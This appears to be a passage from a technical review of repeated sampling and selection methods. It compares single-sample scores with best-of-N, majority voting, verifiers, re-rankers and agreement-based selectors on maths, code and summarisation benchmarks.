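The plain vote scored 35.37 points below coverage. Weighting the vote by the verifier's estimates recovered 4.43 of those points, or 12.5%. Going from 8 samples to 16 raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, but raised the weighted vote's score only from 37.87% to 37.99%. A generator with twice as many parameters added 2.8 points to coverage but only 0.6 to the weighted vote's score, which could be due to chance.

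Most of the lost problems had very few correct samples. When exactly one of the 16 was correct, best-of-16 returned its answer 14.8% of the time and the weighted vote 4.9%. The weighted vote did worse than picking a sample at random, which would have succeeded 6.25% of the time, because voting suppresses a correct answer that appears only once. When three or more samples were correct, the weighted vote did better than best-of-16, succeeding 75.6% of the time compared with about 68%.

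The verifier was more useful on 184 hard problems that the specialised solver had been able to solve. On these problems, the plain vote scored 42.9%, the weighted vote scored 53.4%, and coverage was 79.4%, so the weighted vote closed 29% of the gap between the plain vote and coverage. The share of the gap that a selector closes on one set of problems may therefore be a poor guide to the share it closes on another, even within geometry.

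Coverage in this study also counts correct numbers reached through poor reasoning. Yue and Qu gave GPT-5.4 one derivation with a correct answer for each of 195 problems, without telling it which answers were correct. It judged only 12 of the derivations to be supported by the given facts. Human reviewers checked 20 of its verdicts and agreed with all of them. GPT-5.4 may have been too strict in places, since about 12% of its rejections involved facts that the written description left open. Even so, the 68.9% does not measure the share of problems for which the model found a valid derivation.

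### Competition and research mathematics

The gap on competition problems is smaller for stronger models. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) reports results for a 397-billion-parameter model on the 2025 problems of HMMT, a tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT. The model's average over 16 samples was 82.3%, and its coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once, was 93.3%, a gap of 11 points.

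Olympiad problems require a full proof, so a system can't vote on a final number or check it against an answer key. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a Nemotron system that searched for proofs at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and used models to choose among them. Four of its six submissions earned full credit, and all four had passed the final selection panel within 76 minutes. The search then stalled until the 4.5-hour deadline. The system found a new solution to Problem 6 only after almost eight and a half hours of total search time. The paper also describes an error made by both the system's own verifier and an independent jury of models, which it attributes to a shared blind spot. Adding more judges of the same kind may not fix such an error.

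FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, has much harder problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives coverage for up to 32 runs of GPT-5 and 16 of ChatGPT Agent on the 290 problems in the benchmark's three lower tiers.

| Runs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |
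| ChatGPT Agent | 27% | 34% | 40% | 45% | 49% | – |

Each doubling gained less than the one before, and Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. As a check, it ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems that no run had solved, and every attempt failed. This makes it unlikely that GPT-5 would solve many more problems with somewhat more attempts, though it doesn't prove that the success rates are zero. Lucky guesses hardly affect the scores, because most answers are large integers or complicated expressions.

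ChatGPT Agent solved fewer FrontierMath problems than GPT-5 in a single run but more across repeated runs. Its runs solved 14 problems that no other model had solved, while GPT-5's 32 runs added only one. Epoch AI notes that ChatGPT Agent was the only model with web search, and that some FrontierMath problems depend on adapting obscure published results. A model that doesn't know such a result and can't search for it can't easily make up for that with more samples.

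Across all its runs of all models, Epoch AI found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once, and guessed that repeated runs of those models would level off below 70%. In 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the same tiers in a revised version of the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Even allowing for the revisions, the limit estimated from the earlier models did not hold for this later one.

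### Why the gap shrinks near the top

A model that scores 87% with one sample can gain at most 13 points from any number of further samples. Headroom can never exceed 100% minus the single-sample score, so it has to shrink as a benchmark saturates, which means that models approach the maximum score. It is also small for very weak models, because $k$ samples can raise the score at most $k$-fold. For one problem with success probability $p$, the gain in coverage from a second sample is

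$$1-(1-p)^2-p=p(1-p)$$

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, drawing a second independent sample raises the chance of at least one correct answer by $p(1-p)$. This gain is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1 and peaks at 25 points when $p=0.5$. With ten samples, the largest gain over a single sample is about 70 points, at a success rate of about 23%. OpenAI's results for voting over 64 samples on AIME 2024 follow a similar curve. Voting added 4 points for GPT-4o, which scored 9% with a single sample, 12 points for o1-preview, which scored 45%, and 9 points for o1, which scored 74%.

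Dividing the gap by the single-sample failure rate makes benchmarks with different single-sample scores easier to compare. The result is the share of single-sample failures that additional samples eliminate.

| Model and benchmark | Samples | One sample | Selected | Coverage | Gap in points | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, HumanEval (2021) | 100 | 28.8% | – | 72.3% | 44 | 61% |
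| Codex, APPS introductory (2021) | 1,000 | 4.1% | 22.8% | 25.0% | 21 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite (2024) | 250 | 15.9% | – | 56% | 40 | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH (2024) | 10,000 | 27% | 43% | 98.4% | 71 | 98% |
| GPT-5, FrontierMath (2025) | 32 | 29% | – | 46% | 17 | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, formal geometry (2026) | 16 | 24.2% | 38.0% | 68.9% | 45 | 59% |
| 397-billion-parameter model, HMMT 2025 (2026) | 16 | 82.3% | – | 93.3% | 11 | 62% |

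The HMMT gap is a quarter the size of the Codex gap, but repeated sampling removed about the same share of failures in both cases, using 16 samples for HMMT and 100 for Codex. The comparison is loose because the models and sample counts differ, but it shows that a small gap in points can correspond to a large effect on the problems a model has not yet mastered.

Suppose a model always solves 95 of 100 problems and has a 10% chance on each of the other five. Its single-sample score is 95.5%, and ten samples raise coverage to 98.3%, a gap of about 3 points. On a new benchmark made only of problems like those five, the same model's coverage would rise from 10% to 65%, a gap of 55 points.

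In other cases, more samples barely reduce the remaining failures, as with GPT-6.2 Astra on *Humanity's First Exam*, the set of easy questions by Kelly and colleagues. Some failures may also come from errors in the benchmark. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one of Brown and colleagues' 128 grade-school problems within 10,000 attempts each, and the answer key for the remaining problem was wrong.

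Harder problems give the clearest evidence that extra samples still help after scores on easier problems saturate. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the benchmark's 48 hardest problems. Each run solved six problems, and together they solved eight. In 2026, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that ten runs of GPT-5.4 together solved 38% of that tier, the same score that the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro reached in a single run.

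Tier 4 is now close to saturation too, with Claude Fable 5 at 88%. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* introduces a harder set of 68 problems, none of which had a known solution in August 2026. Such a set again leaves room for a large gap between single-sample and multi-sample scores, though GPT-5's hundreds of failed retries on FrontierMath suggest that extra samples may not produce one.

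## How large is the gap on summarisation?

Choosing among several summaries can also greatly raise the score, at least on ROUGE, a family of measures of word overlap with a reference summary. With 15 candidates per text, always picking the highest-scoring one adds about 7 to 10 points of ROUGE-1. Systems that chose without seeing the reference recovered at most about a third of that gain. Human judges preferred the chosen summaries on some datasets and saw almost no difference on others.

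There is no single correct summary, so the oracle here picks the candidate with the highest ROUGE score. This candidate is closest to one particular reference text, but a reader might choose a different candidate.

### Oracle scores for PEGASUS

*SummaReranker* (Ravaut, Joty and Chen, 2022) measures the oracle gain for PEGASUS, a 2020 summarisation model, on CNN/DailyMail, XSum and Reddit TIFU. Reddit TIFU is a collection of posts about embarrassing mishaps, with summaries of about 21 words.

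Their baseline scores the output of beam search, PEGASUS's usual method, so it is not quite a single-sample score. Beam search develops several texts in parallel, keeps the most probable ones at each step, and returns only the most probable finished text, called the top beam. Ravaut and colleagues kept 15 finished texts instead of one. They also generated 15 candidates with each of three other methods: top-k sampling, top-p sampling and diverse beam search, which penalises candidates for resembling each other.

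| Dataset | Top beam | Oracle, 15 beam candidates | Oracle, 60 candidates from four methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 44.23 | 51.06 | 57.70 |
| XSum | 47.33 | 56.07 | 62.30 |
| Reddit TIFU | 26.28 | 36.08 | 43.25 |

All the scores are ROUGE-1. Ravaut and colleagues point out that the 13-point gain on CNN/DailyMail exceeds five years of progress in neural summarisation, and they infer that current models are not used to their full capacity. This inference is only as reliable as ROUGE's ability to distinguish between summaries of the same article.

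### How much re-rankers recovered

A re-ranker is a best-of-N selector. SummaReranker is a trained language model that takes the article and one candidate summary and estimates whether that candidate has the best ROUGE score in the pool. It needs reference summaries only during training. To make its training candidates realistic, Ravaut and colleagues trained one summarisation model on each half of the data and had each model summarise the other half.

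| Dataset | Top beam | SummaReranker | Oracle | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 44.23 | 46.13 | 51.06 | 28% |
| XSum | 47.33 | 48.12 | 56.07 | 9% |
| Reddit TIFU | 26.28 | 29.57 | 36.08 | 34% |

All three columns of scores use the same 15 beam candidates. The Reddit TIFU result makes the re-ranker look somewhat better than it is, because part of the 34% comes from replacing a top beam that scored lower than a randomly chosen candidate.

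Larger candidate pools did not help SummaReranker much. On CNN/DailyMail, it scored 47.16 with 30 candidates and 47.04 with 60, although the oracle score kept rising. It also rarely picked a best-scoring candidate. With 15 candidates from diverse beam search on XSum, it did so 16.6% of the time, compared with 14.6% for taking the summarisation model's top-ranked candidate and 8.1% for choosing at random.

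*Unsupervised Summarization Re-ranking* (Ravaut, Joty and Chen, 2022) describes SummScore, which works without any human-written summaries. It gives each candidate a weighted score for its overlap with the article, its similarity in meaning, its length and its lack of repetition. The weights come from a search for the combination that best matches a makeshift reference, such as the article's first three sentences. With 20 beam candidates from a PEGASUS model not trained on CNN/DailyMail summaries, SummScore raised ROUGE-1 from 35.47 to 36.92. The oracle reached 42.62, so SummScore recovered 20% of the possible gain.

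For ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), SummScore raised ROUGE-1 from 40.79 to 42.05 on CNN/DailyMail but lowered it from 30.48 to 27.97 on XSum. Ravaut and colleagues suggest that sentences taken from an article are a poor substitute for XSum's newly written references.

Pernes, Mendes and Martins (2022), in *Improving abstractive summarization with energy-based re-ranking*, trained a re-ranker to order candidate summaries as a chosen metric would. It gives each candidate a score called "energy", which is lower for better summaries. With eight candidates from BART, another summarisation model, and a re-ranker trained to imitate ROUGE-L, ROUGE-1 rose from 43.64 to 44.90 on CNN/DailyMail and from 42.67 to 43.63 on XSum. These gains of about one point are small compared with the oracle gains for PEGASUS, though the models and pool sizes differ.

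### Is the oracle gain a gain in quality?

The recovery rates may be low because the re-rankers missed summaries that were clearly better, or because the oracle's choices were better mainly in ways that no selector could predict, such as happening to use the reference's words.

Chance alone can produce a large oracle gain. Suppose 15 summaries of an article are equally good, but their ROUGE scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of 15 normal draws is on average about 1.74 standard deviations above the mean, so the oracle gain would be $1.74\times5$, or almost 9 points, with no improvement in quality. With 60 summaries, the gain would be nearly 12 points.

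A standard deviation of about 5 points is realistic. Ravaut and colleagues drew 20 summaries per article by top-p sampling for the SummScore paper. A random summary averaged 32.12, the best 40.19 and the worst 24.09. The best and worst are almost equally far from the average, and for 20 draws from a normal distribution, those distances imply a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. Real differences in quality could produce the same pattern as noise, so comparisons with human judgement are needed to separate the two.

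In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) paid labelers to compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. ROUGE scores matched the labelers' preferences about 57% of the time when the summaries came from models trained to imitate human-written ones. For summaries from a stronger model trained on human preferences, agreement fell to about 50%, the same as guessing.

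A simple model converts these rates into the value of choosing by ROUGE. If ROUGE and a labeler's judgement follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, they rank a random pair in the same order with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

An agreement rate of 57% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. Picking the summary with the highest ROUGE score out of 15 then raises the labeler's average judgement by $0.22\times1.74$, or about 0.38 standard deviations. The labeler would prefer the chosen summary to a new random one about 61% of the time, compared with about 94% if the selector predicted the labeler's judgement perfectly. At 50% agreement, choosing by ROUGE would raise the ROUGE score but not the labeler's average judgement.

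For summaries, the oracle score is an upper bound only on ROUGE. A selector without access to the reference can choose summaries that readers prefer to the oracle's.

### How wording and length move ROUGE

ROUGE-1 usually combines two shares, the share of the candidate's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the candidate. If the two texts have $c$ and $r$ words and $m$ of them match, the combined score is

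$$\frac{2m}{c+r}$$

XSum references average 23 words. A 23-word summary with 11 matching words scores 47.8%, close to the score of the PEGASUS top beam. With 13 matching words, it scores 56.5%, close to the oracle score for 15 candidates. The oracle gain on XSum is therefore about two more matching words per summary. Those words might add a missing fact, or they might replace "shut" with "closed" because the reference writer happened to choose it.

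Length has a similar effect. Removing four unmatched words from the same summary raises its score from 47.8% to 52.4%. Adding five unmatched words instead lowers it to 43.1%, even if the added words are true and important.

Ravaut and colleagues give an example with 15 candidate summaries of an article about the footballer Ángel Di María's new tattoo of the number 7. One candidate garbled the story by putting the Manchester United number 7 shirt on his left arm, and scored 38.6. Another correctly described a number 7 tattoo on that arm, and scored 37.8. A third, also correct, scored 61.2, partly because it mentioned Argentina's number 7 shirt as well. SummaReranker ranked the garbled summary last.

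In *A Decoding Algorithm for Length-Control Summarization Based on Directed Acyclic Transformers*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) generated news headlines within a fixed word limit and trained a re-ranker to choose among 20 candidates of the same length. When the limit was 20% of the article's length, the re-ranker raised ROUGE-1 from 35.63 to 36.34. At 25%, it raised ROUGE-1 by 0.44 points but lowered ROUGE-2 by 0.18. Selection can therefore raise ROUGE-1 without changing the length, though both gains were less than a point.

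The references can also be poor. On CNN/DailyMail, labelers in the study by Stiennon and colleagues rated the references 5.54 out of 7 on average, and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. Those three sentences were longer than the references, but they still scored slightly higher, at 5.68, after an adjustment for length. The researchers examined 20 cases in which labelers strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of them the reference omitted a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. This is probably because the references are website highlights, written for readers who have already seen the headline. An oracle that picks the candidate closest to such a reference can select summaries with the same omissions.

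*LLM-ReSum* (2026), a more recent paper that compares 14 metrics with human judgements on seven datasets, also gives reason to doubt that automatic metrics can replace readers. It cites evidence that conventional metrics often fail to capture factual consistency, coverage of the source and fluency.

### What human judges preferred

Stiennon and colleagues also tested best-of-N selection. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from a model with 1.3 billion parameters and selected one by either ROUGE or a reward model trained on human comparisons. Labelers then compared the selected summary with the reference. Selecting by ROUGE did not consistently improve quality. As N grew very large, quality fell with both methods, but it fell much sooner with ROUGE. Even at its best N, ROUGE selected summaries that labelers preferred to the reference much less often than the reward models' best selections.

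This is strong evidence against reading ROUGE gains as quality gains. It is also some of the best evidence that a real gap exists, because people preferred the summaries that reward models selected from the same pools. The agreement rates also support this. The larger of the two main reward models agreed with labelers about 71% of the time on pairs from this 1.3-billion-parameter model, slightly more often than labelers agreed with each other. Under the normal model above, a labeler would prefer the best of 15 summaries chosen by that reward model to a random one about 79% of the time, compared with 61% for ROUGE.

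Length may account for some of that preference. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a shorter account of the same study, notes that labelers tended to prefer longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the preference rate for the larger preference-trained model from 70% to 65%. Those figures are for a model trained against the reward model rather than for best-of-N, but the reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only about 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time.

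The tests of re-rankers were much smaller. For SummaReranker, three graduate students compared its choices with the top beam on 50 texts from each dataset and picked the more faithful summary. On CNN/DailyMail, they chose the re-ranked summary 49% of the time and the top beam 32%, and the rest were ties. If each text counts as one vote, chance would produce a lead of that size about one time in five. On Reddit TIFU, they chose the re-ranked summary 58% of the time. On XSum, where the re-ranker had recovered only 9% of the oracle gain, they chose the re-ranked summary 30% of the time and the top beam 28%, with 42% ties.

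In a similar test on 50 CNN/DailyMail articles, judges found SummScore's choice more informative on an average of 20.7 articles and the top beam more informative on 11.3. For factual consistency, they preferred SummScore's choice on an average of 19.3 articles and the top beam on 14.7.

Pernes and colleagues asked two linguists to compare summaries of 30 articles from each news dataset. For this test, they trained the re-ranker on automatic measures of factual consistency and relevance instead of ROUGE.

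| Criterion | CNN/DailyMail, re-ranked better | CNN/DailyMail, BART better | XSum, re-ranked better | XSum, BART better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency | 13% | 7% | 15% | 13% |
| Relevance | 30% | 18% | 12% | 12% |
| Fluency | 24% | 18% | 30% | 7% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. On XSum, the only clear improvement was in fluency, which was not a target of the training.

In the same study, an automatic consistency metric disagreed with the linguists. The re-ranked summaries scored higher than those of a rival system, CLIFF, on 22 of the 30 XSum articles, but the linguists judged CLIFF more consistent in 27% of comparisons and the re-ranked summary more consistent in only 10%. Both linguists agreed that CLIFF was more consistent in three cases. The re-ranked summary contained an obvious invention in all three, yet it still scored higher on the metric in two of them.

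Some newer studies of summarisation address related questions rather than the size of the gap itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, tested best-of-N with 5 to 20 candidates on CNN/DailyMail, among other tasks. Their method compares the candidates after the first few words, keeps the most typical one and abandons the rest. They mainly claim that it matches full best-of-N with far fewer computing resources, which leaves open how much either method improves on one sample. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge to compare their whole system with others, rather than to compare selected summaries with single ones.

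*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares five current models with human writers on five datasets. Human raters and model judges both favoured the human summaries for informativeness and faithfulness, while several models matched or slightly beat people on coherence and conciseness. Single summaries from these models therefore still have room to improve in content. A comparison with human writers can't show whether 15 samples from the same model would include a better summary.

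### What would show a real gap

A direct test would draw N summaries of each article from one current model and select one without using the reference summary. Judges would then compare it with one drawn at random from the same N, without knowing which was which. How often they preferred the selected summary would measure what selection adds for readers.

Measuring the full headroom also requires an oracle based on quality. One group of people could read all N summaries and pick the best, and a second group could compare that choice with a random sample. The groups must be separate. If a single judge rates 15 equally good summaries with random errors of one point on a seven-point scale, the highest-rated summary will appear about 1.7 points better than average. A second judge, whose errors are independent, would on average find no difference.

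The test also has to account for length. Researchers can restrict the pool to summaries of similar length, as Huang and colleagues did, or adjust for length afterwards. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each preference from the systems involved and the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to calculate the preference rate at equal lengths. Length is still a problem when models act as judges. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) cites evidence that length alone can strongly affect perceived quality, and that model judges are unstable when they compare two good summaries. Huang and colleagues reduced one source of instability by asking GPT-4 about each pair four times, varying the order and labels.

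With 50 articles and one vote on each, a preference rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the test would probably miss a modest but useful improvement. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes nearly 400 articles. Judges should rate informativeness and faithfulness separately from fluency, because a selector that only finds smoother sentences would not fix the main weakness of current summaries.

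## How well can agreement among samples pick the output?

Agreement is the easiest evidence to obtain for choosing among samples, because measuring it takes no test suite, answer key or trained grader. Choosing by agreement works well when correct outputs resemble each other and wrong ones differ from one another. It works badly when a model keeps making the same mistake, and drawing more samples can then make the result worse.

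### Majority voting and its ceiling

Wang and colleagues proposed majority voting on the assumption that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, reach the same final answer more often than faulty ones do. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for that sample gave almost the same score, 74.1%, because those probabilities were about equal across samples.

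Two hypothetical questions show when voting works. For the first, the correct answer has a probability of 0.4 and every wrong sample gives a different answer. For the second, the correct answer has a probability of 0.3, one popular wrong answer has a probability of 0.4, and the remaining samples all give different answers. The table gives the chance that a vote picks the correct answer, with ties broken at random.

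| Samples in the vote | Wrong answers all differ | One popular wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 5 | 71% | 36% |
| 50 | 100% | 20% |
| 300 | 100% | 2% |

When the wrong answers all differ, the correct answer wins without a majority, because it only needs more votes than any one wrong answer. When one wrong answer is popular, voting over a few samples still helps slightly by discarding the scattered answers, but voting over many fails, as on problem C in the earlier four-problem benchmark.

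As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of giving it. The vote therefore converges on the model's most common answer, and the vote's benchmark score approaches the share of problems where that answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this share the modal ceiling. A vote with few samples can exceed it, as the five-sample vote does on the question with a popular wrong answer, where the ceiling is zero.

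Bay and Yearick measured how far the vote levels off below coverage, using existing records of repeated sampling.

| Model and benchmark | Samples per problem | One sample | Large vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |

On MATH-500, the vote's accuracy levelled off by about 64 samples. Llama-3.2-1B answered correctly more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the vote's 45% accuracy therefore came from problems where most samples were wrong, but the wrong answers varied enough for the correct one to get the most votes.

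Bay and Yearick suggest that a vote needs roughly as many samples as the model has "effective" answers to a problem. They define this number as $1/\sum_a p_a^2$, where $p_a$ is the probability of answer $a$. Four equally likely answers give a value of 4, and the median on MATH-500 was about 13. This rule can greatly underestimate the number of samples needed when two answers are close. The question with the popular wrong answer has about four effective answers, but its vote takes hundreds of samples to settle. If the two leading answers have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the leader's expected margin after $N$ samples is $N(p_1-p_2)$, while the random variation in that margin is about $\sqrt{N(p_1+p_2)}$. The margin exceeds the variation only when $N$ is above about

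$$\frac{p_1+p_2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, this is 70 samples, and a reliable result takes several times as many.

### Strong agreement on wrong answers

Voting can raise a benchmark's average score while lowering the chance of a correct answer on most of its questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Voting raised the average score from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B. But it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

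These results are consistent. A vote score of about 37% means the most common answer is wrong on about 63% of the questions, and a large vote lowers the score on most of those. Many of the losses are small, since a question the model answers correctly 5% of the time can lose only 5 points, while the gains reached 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama. Llama's single-sample score was close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so its results show little about voting by a competent model.

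A system could avoid some of this harm if agreement among samples showed when a vote was trustworthy. Bahuguna tested a rule that drew eight samples, accepted their most common answer if at least 75% of them agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. The rule used 37% fewer samples than voting over 64 on every question, but it did not improve Qwen's accuracy, which was almost the same at 36.8%. Even on the questions with the strongest agreement, Qwen's most common answer was correct only 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, lower than on its questions with the weakest agreement.

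*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines batches of samples whose vote was wrong. It uses other batches for the same question to estimate how often the model gives each answer, then simulates independent samples with those frequencies to see how much they agree. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced almost all of the real agreement on GPQA Diamond and AIME. A model's steady preference for one wrong answer is therefore enough to produce a wrong vote with high agreement.

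For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond but only 59% to 78% on AIME. The GPT-4.1 samples came from a different collection process, so the difference may not be due to the model. Zhang and colleagues also found that agreement gives some indication of whether a vote is correct. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong vote, the correct vote had the higher agreement 61% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

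### From matching answers to similar texts

On free text, a selector has to compare similar outputs instead of counting identical ones. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method with a long history in machine translation, returns the sample with the highest average similarity to the others. The name comes from decision theory, where the Bayes risk is the expected loss from a choice. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, define it as choosing the output with the highest expected similarity to the model's other possible outputs. With $N$ samples $y_1,\dots,y_N$ and a similarity measure $u$, a system estimates this as

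$$\hat{y}=\underset{y_i}{\arg\max}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}u(y_i,y_j)$$

If $u$ is 1 when two samples have the same final answer and 0 when they don't, this formula is a majority vote. For summaries, $u$ can be ROUGE-1 or a measure that a trained model computes. The table applies ROUGE-1 to four short summaries of the same article.

| Summary | Average ROUGE-1 with the other three |
|---|---|
| The council closed the old bridge | 69% |
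| The council shut the bridge | 61% |
| The city closed the old bridge | 57% |
| The council opened a new bridge | 46% |

The method returns the summary in the top row. It gives the lowest score to the summary that contradicts the others, though it has no access to the article. If three of the four summaries had described a new bridge, the method would probably have returned one of those.

Universal self-consistency uses a language model to judge how similar the samples are. It puts all the samples into one prompt and asks the model which response is most consistent with the rest. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* reports that with eight samples from PaLM 2-L, this method scored 90.2% on GSM8K, compared with 90.4% for an ordinary vote and 82.9% for a random sample. On ARCADE, a set of data-science programming tasks, GPT-3.5 scored 30.1% with this method and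 29.8% with a vote that ran the programs and compared their results. On summaries of long government reports, universal self-consistency raised PaLM 2-L's ROUGE-1 from 38.5 to 40.2.

The method does not scale to many samples as well as counting does. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell when the number of samples rose from 8 to 16, possibly because models handle long prompts less well and count imperfectly. The prompt must also hold every sample, so the model's maximum input length limits how many it can compare.

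Choi and Li designed ModeX to find the largest group of similar texts without calling another model. It first measures the word overlap between every pair of samples using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two combined. ModeX computes this for single words, pairs of adjacent words and runs of three words, then adds the three values. For "the council closed the old bridge" and "the city closed the old bridge", the values are 4/6, 3/7 and 2/6, for a total of 1.43 out of a possible 3.

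These totals become the link weights $A_{ij}$ of a graph in which every text is a node. ModeX then assigns each text a number $x_i$ so as to minimise

$$\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}(x_i-x_j)^2$$

The method gives each text a number, and similar texts get similar numbers. The numbers must add up to zero and their squares to one, which rules out giving every text the same number. The solution is the Fiedler vector. Texts with negative numbers form one group and the rest form the other.

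ModeX decides whether to accept the split by computing its conductance. This is the total weight of the links between the two groups, divided by the summed link weights of the texts in whichever group has the smaller sum. If the conductance is below 0.8, ModeX keeps the group with more texts and tries to split it again. Otherwise it rejects the split and returns the text with the highest total similarity to the others in the undivided group, which amounts to minimum Bayes risk decoding within that group.

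The 0.8 threshold allows many splits. If 16 texts were all equally similar to each other, an even split would have a conductance of about 0.53, so ModeX would accept it even though the texts form a single group. The method still beat the average single sample in most of Choi and Li's tests. They acknowledge that word overlap can miss a good paraphrase and that ModeX may reinforce an error that most samples share.

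### Agreement between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and embedding models are designed to place texts with similar meanings close together. Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, used embeddings to find the largest group of similar samples. Their method starts with each sample in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. It then picks the number of clusters that best separates the samples, measured by how much closer each sample is to its own cluster than to the nearest other one. It returns the sample closest to the centre of the largest cluster.

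They drew 512 samples per problem at a temperature of 0.7 for HumanEval, MATH-500 and the first 1,000 articles of CNN/DailyMail. For each pool size from 4 to 256, they drew 50 random subsets of those samples and averaged the scores. The table compares a random sample with the one the method chose from 256 using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen embedding model. The CNN/DailyMail scores are ROUGE-1.

| Model | HumanEval | MATH-500 | CNN/DailyMail |
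|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 66.0 → 70.1 | 52.8 → 63.9 | 29.2 → 30.0 |
| Llama 70B | 79.9 → 80.6 | 70.0 → 78.8 | 29.5 → 30.3 |
| Qwen 8B | 83.5 → 88.1 | 84.5 → 89.9 | 27.8 → 28.2 |
| Qwen 32B | 87.2 → 90.8 | 86.6 → 91.4 | 25.5 → 25.5 |

Ontalvilla and colleagues describe the gains over random choice as up to 4 points on code, up to 17 on mathematics and about 1 ROUGE-1 point on summaries. Their tables support the code figure. On mathematics, the gain from embedding whole outputs was 11 to 12 points at most for Llama 8B, depending on the embedding model and the number of samples. Embeddings of whole outputs also reflect wording and the order of the reasoning, which can separate samples that reach the same answer. The gain reached 16.4 points only when they embedded just the extracted final answer. A majority vote on those extracted answers gained 19.1 points, so counting answers works better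 when a program can extract them.

On summaries, the gains ranged from 0 to 0.8 points. The oracle gains for PEGASUS in the previous section were 7 to 10 points with 15 candidates, so agreement probably recovers only a small part of the possible ROUGE gain. It is unclear from either figure whether readers would notice an improvement.

The HumanEval results are also uncertain. A gain of 4 points on 164 problems means about seven more problems solved. The subsets of 256 samples all come from the same 512, so they overlap heavily, and the spread between them is a poor guide to how the method would perform on other problems.

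The choice of embedding model may matter a lot. When Choi and Li replaced word overlap with embeddings in ModeX, their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 71% on 300 MATH-500 problems, no better than a single sample, while word overlap scored 78%. One of their two embedding methods used Sentence-BERT, from 2019, and the other used the language model's internal representation of the last token. But Ontalvilla and colleagues found gains with internal representations, so differences in selection rules and models may also explain some of the disagreement.

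### What happens with many samples

With only a few samples, universal self-consistency often did better than embedding agreement. For Llama 8B on HumanEval, it scored 70.0% with eight samples, compared with 68.7% for embedding agreement. With 128 samples, its score fell to 67.5%, while the score for embedding agreement rose to 70.1%. On CNN/DailyMail, universal self-consistency did worse than random choice for Llama 8B at every pool size.

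Ontalvilla and colleagues also tested self-certainty, which favours samples whose token probabilities are concentrated on a few options. For Llama 8B on MATH-500, its accuracy peaked at 55.0% with 16 samples and fell to 51.7% with 256, below the 52.8% for a randomly chosen sample. A larger pool is more likely to contain an output that scores well for the wrong reason, such as a confident mistake.

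Agreement between embeddings was steadier, but adding samples did not always improve its score. With Llama 70B on HumanEval, the score peaked at 82.1% with 64 samples and fell to 80.6% with 256. Nearly all of the other gains had levelled off by 64 or 128 samples.

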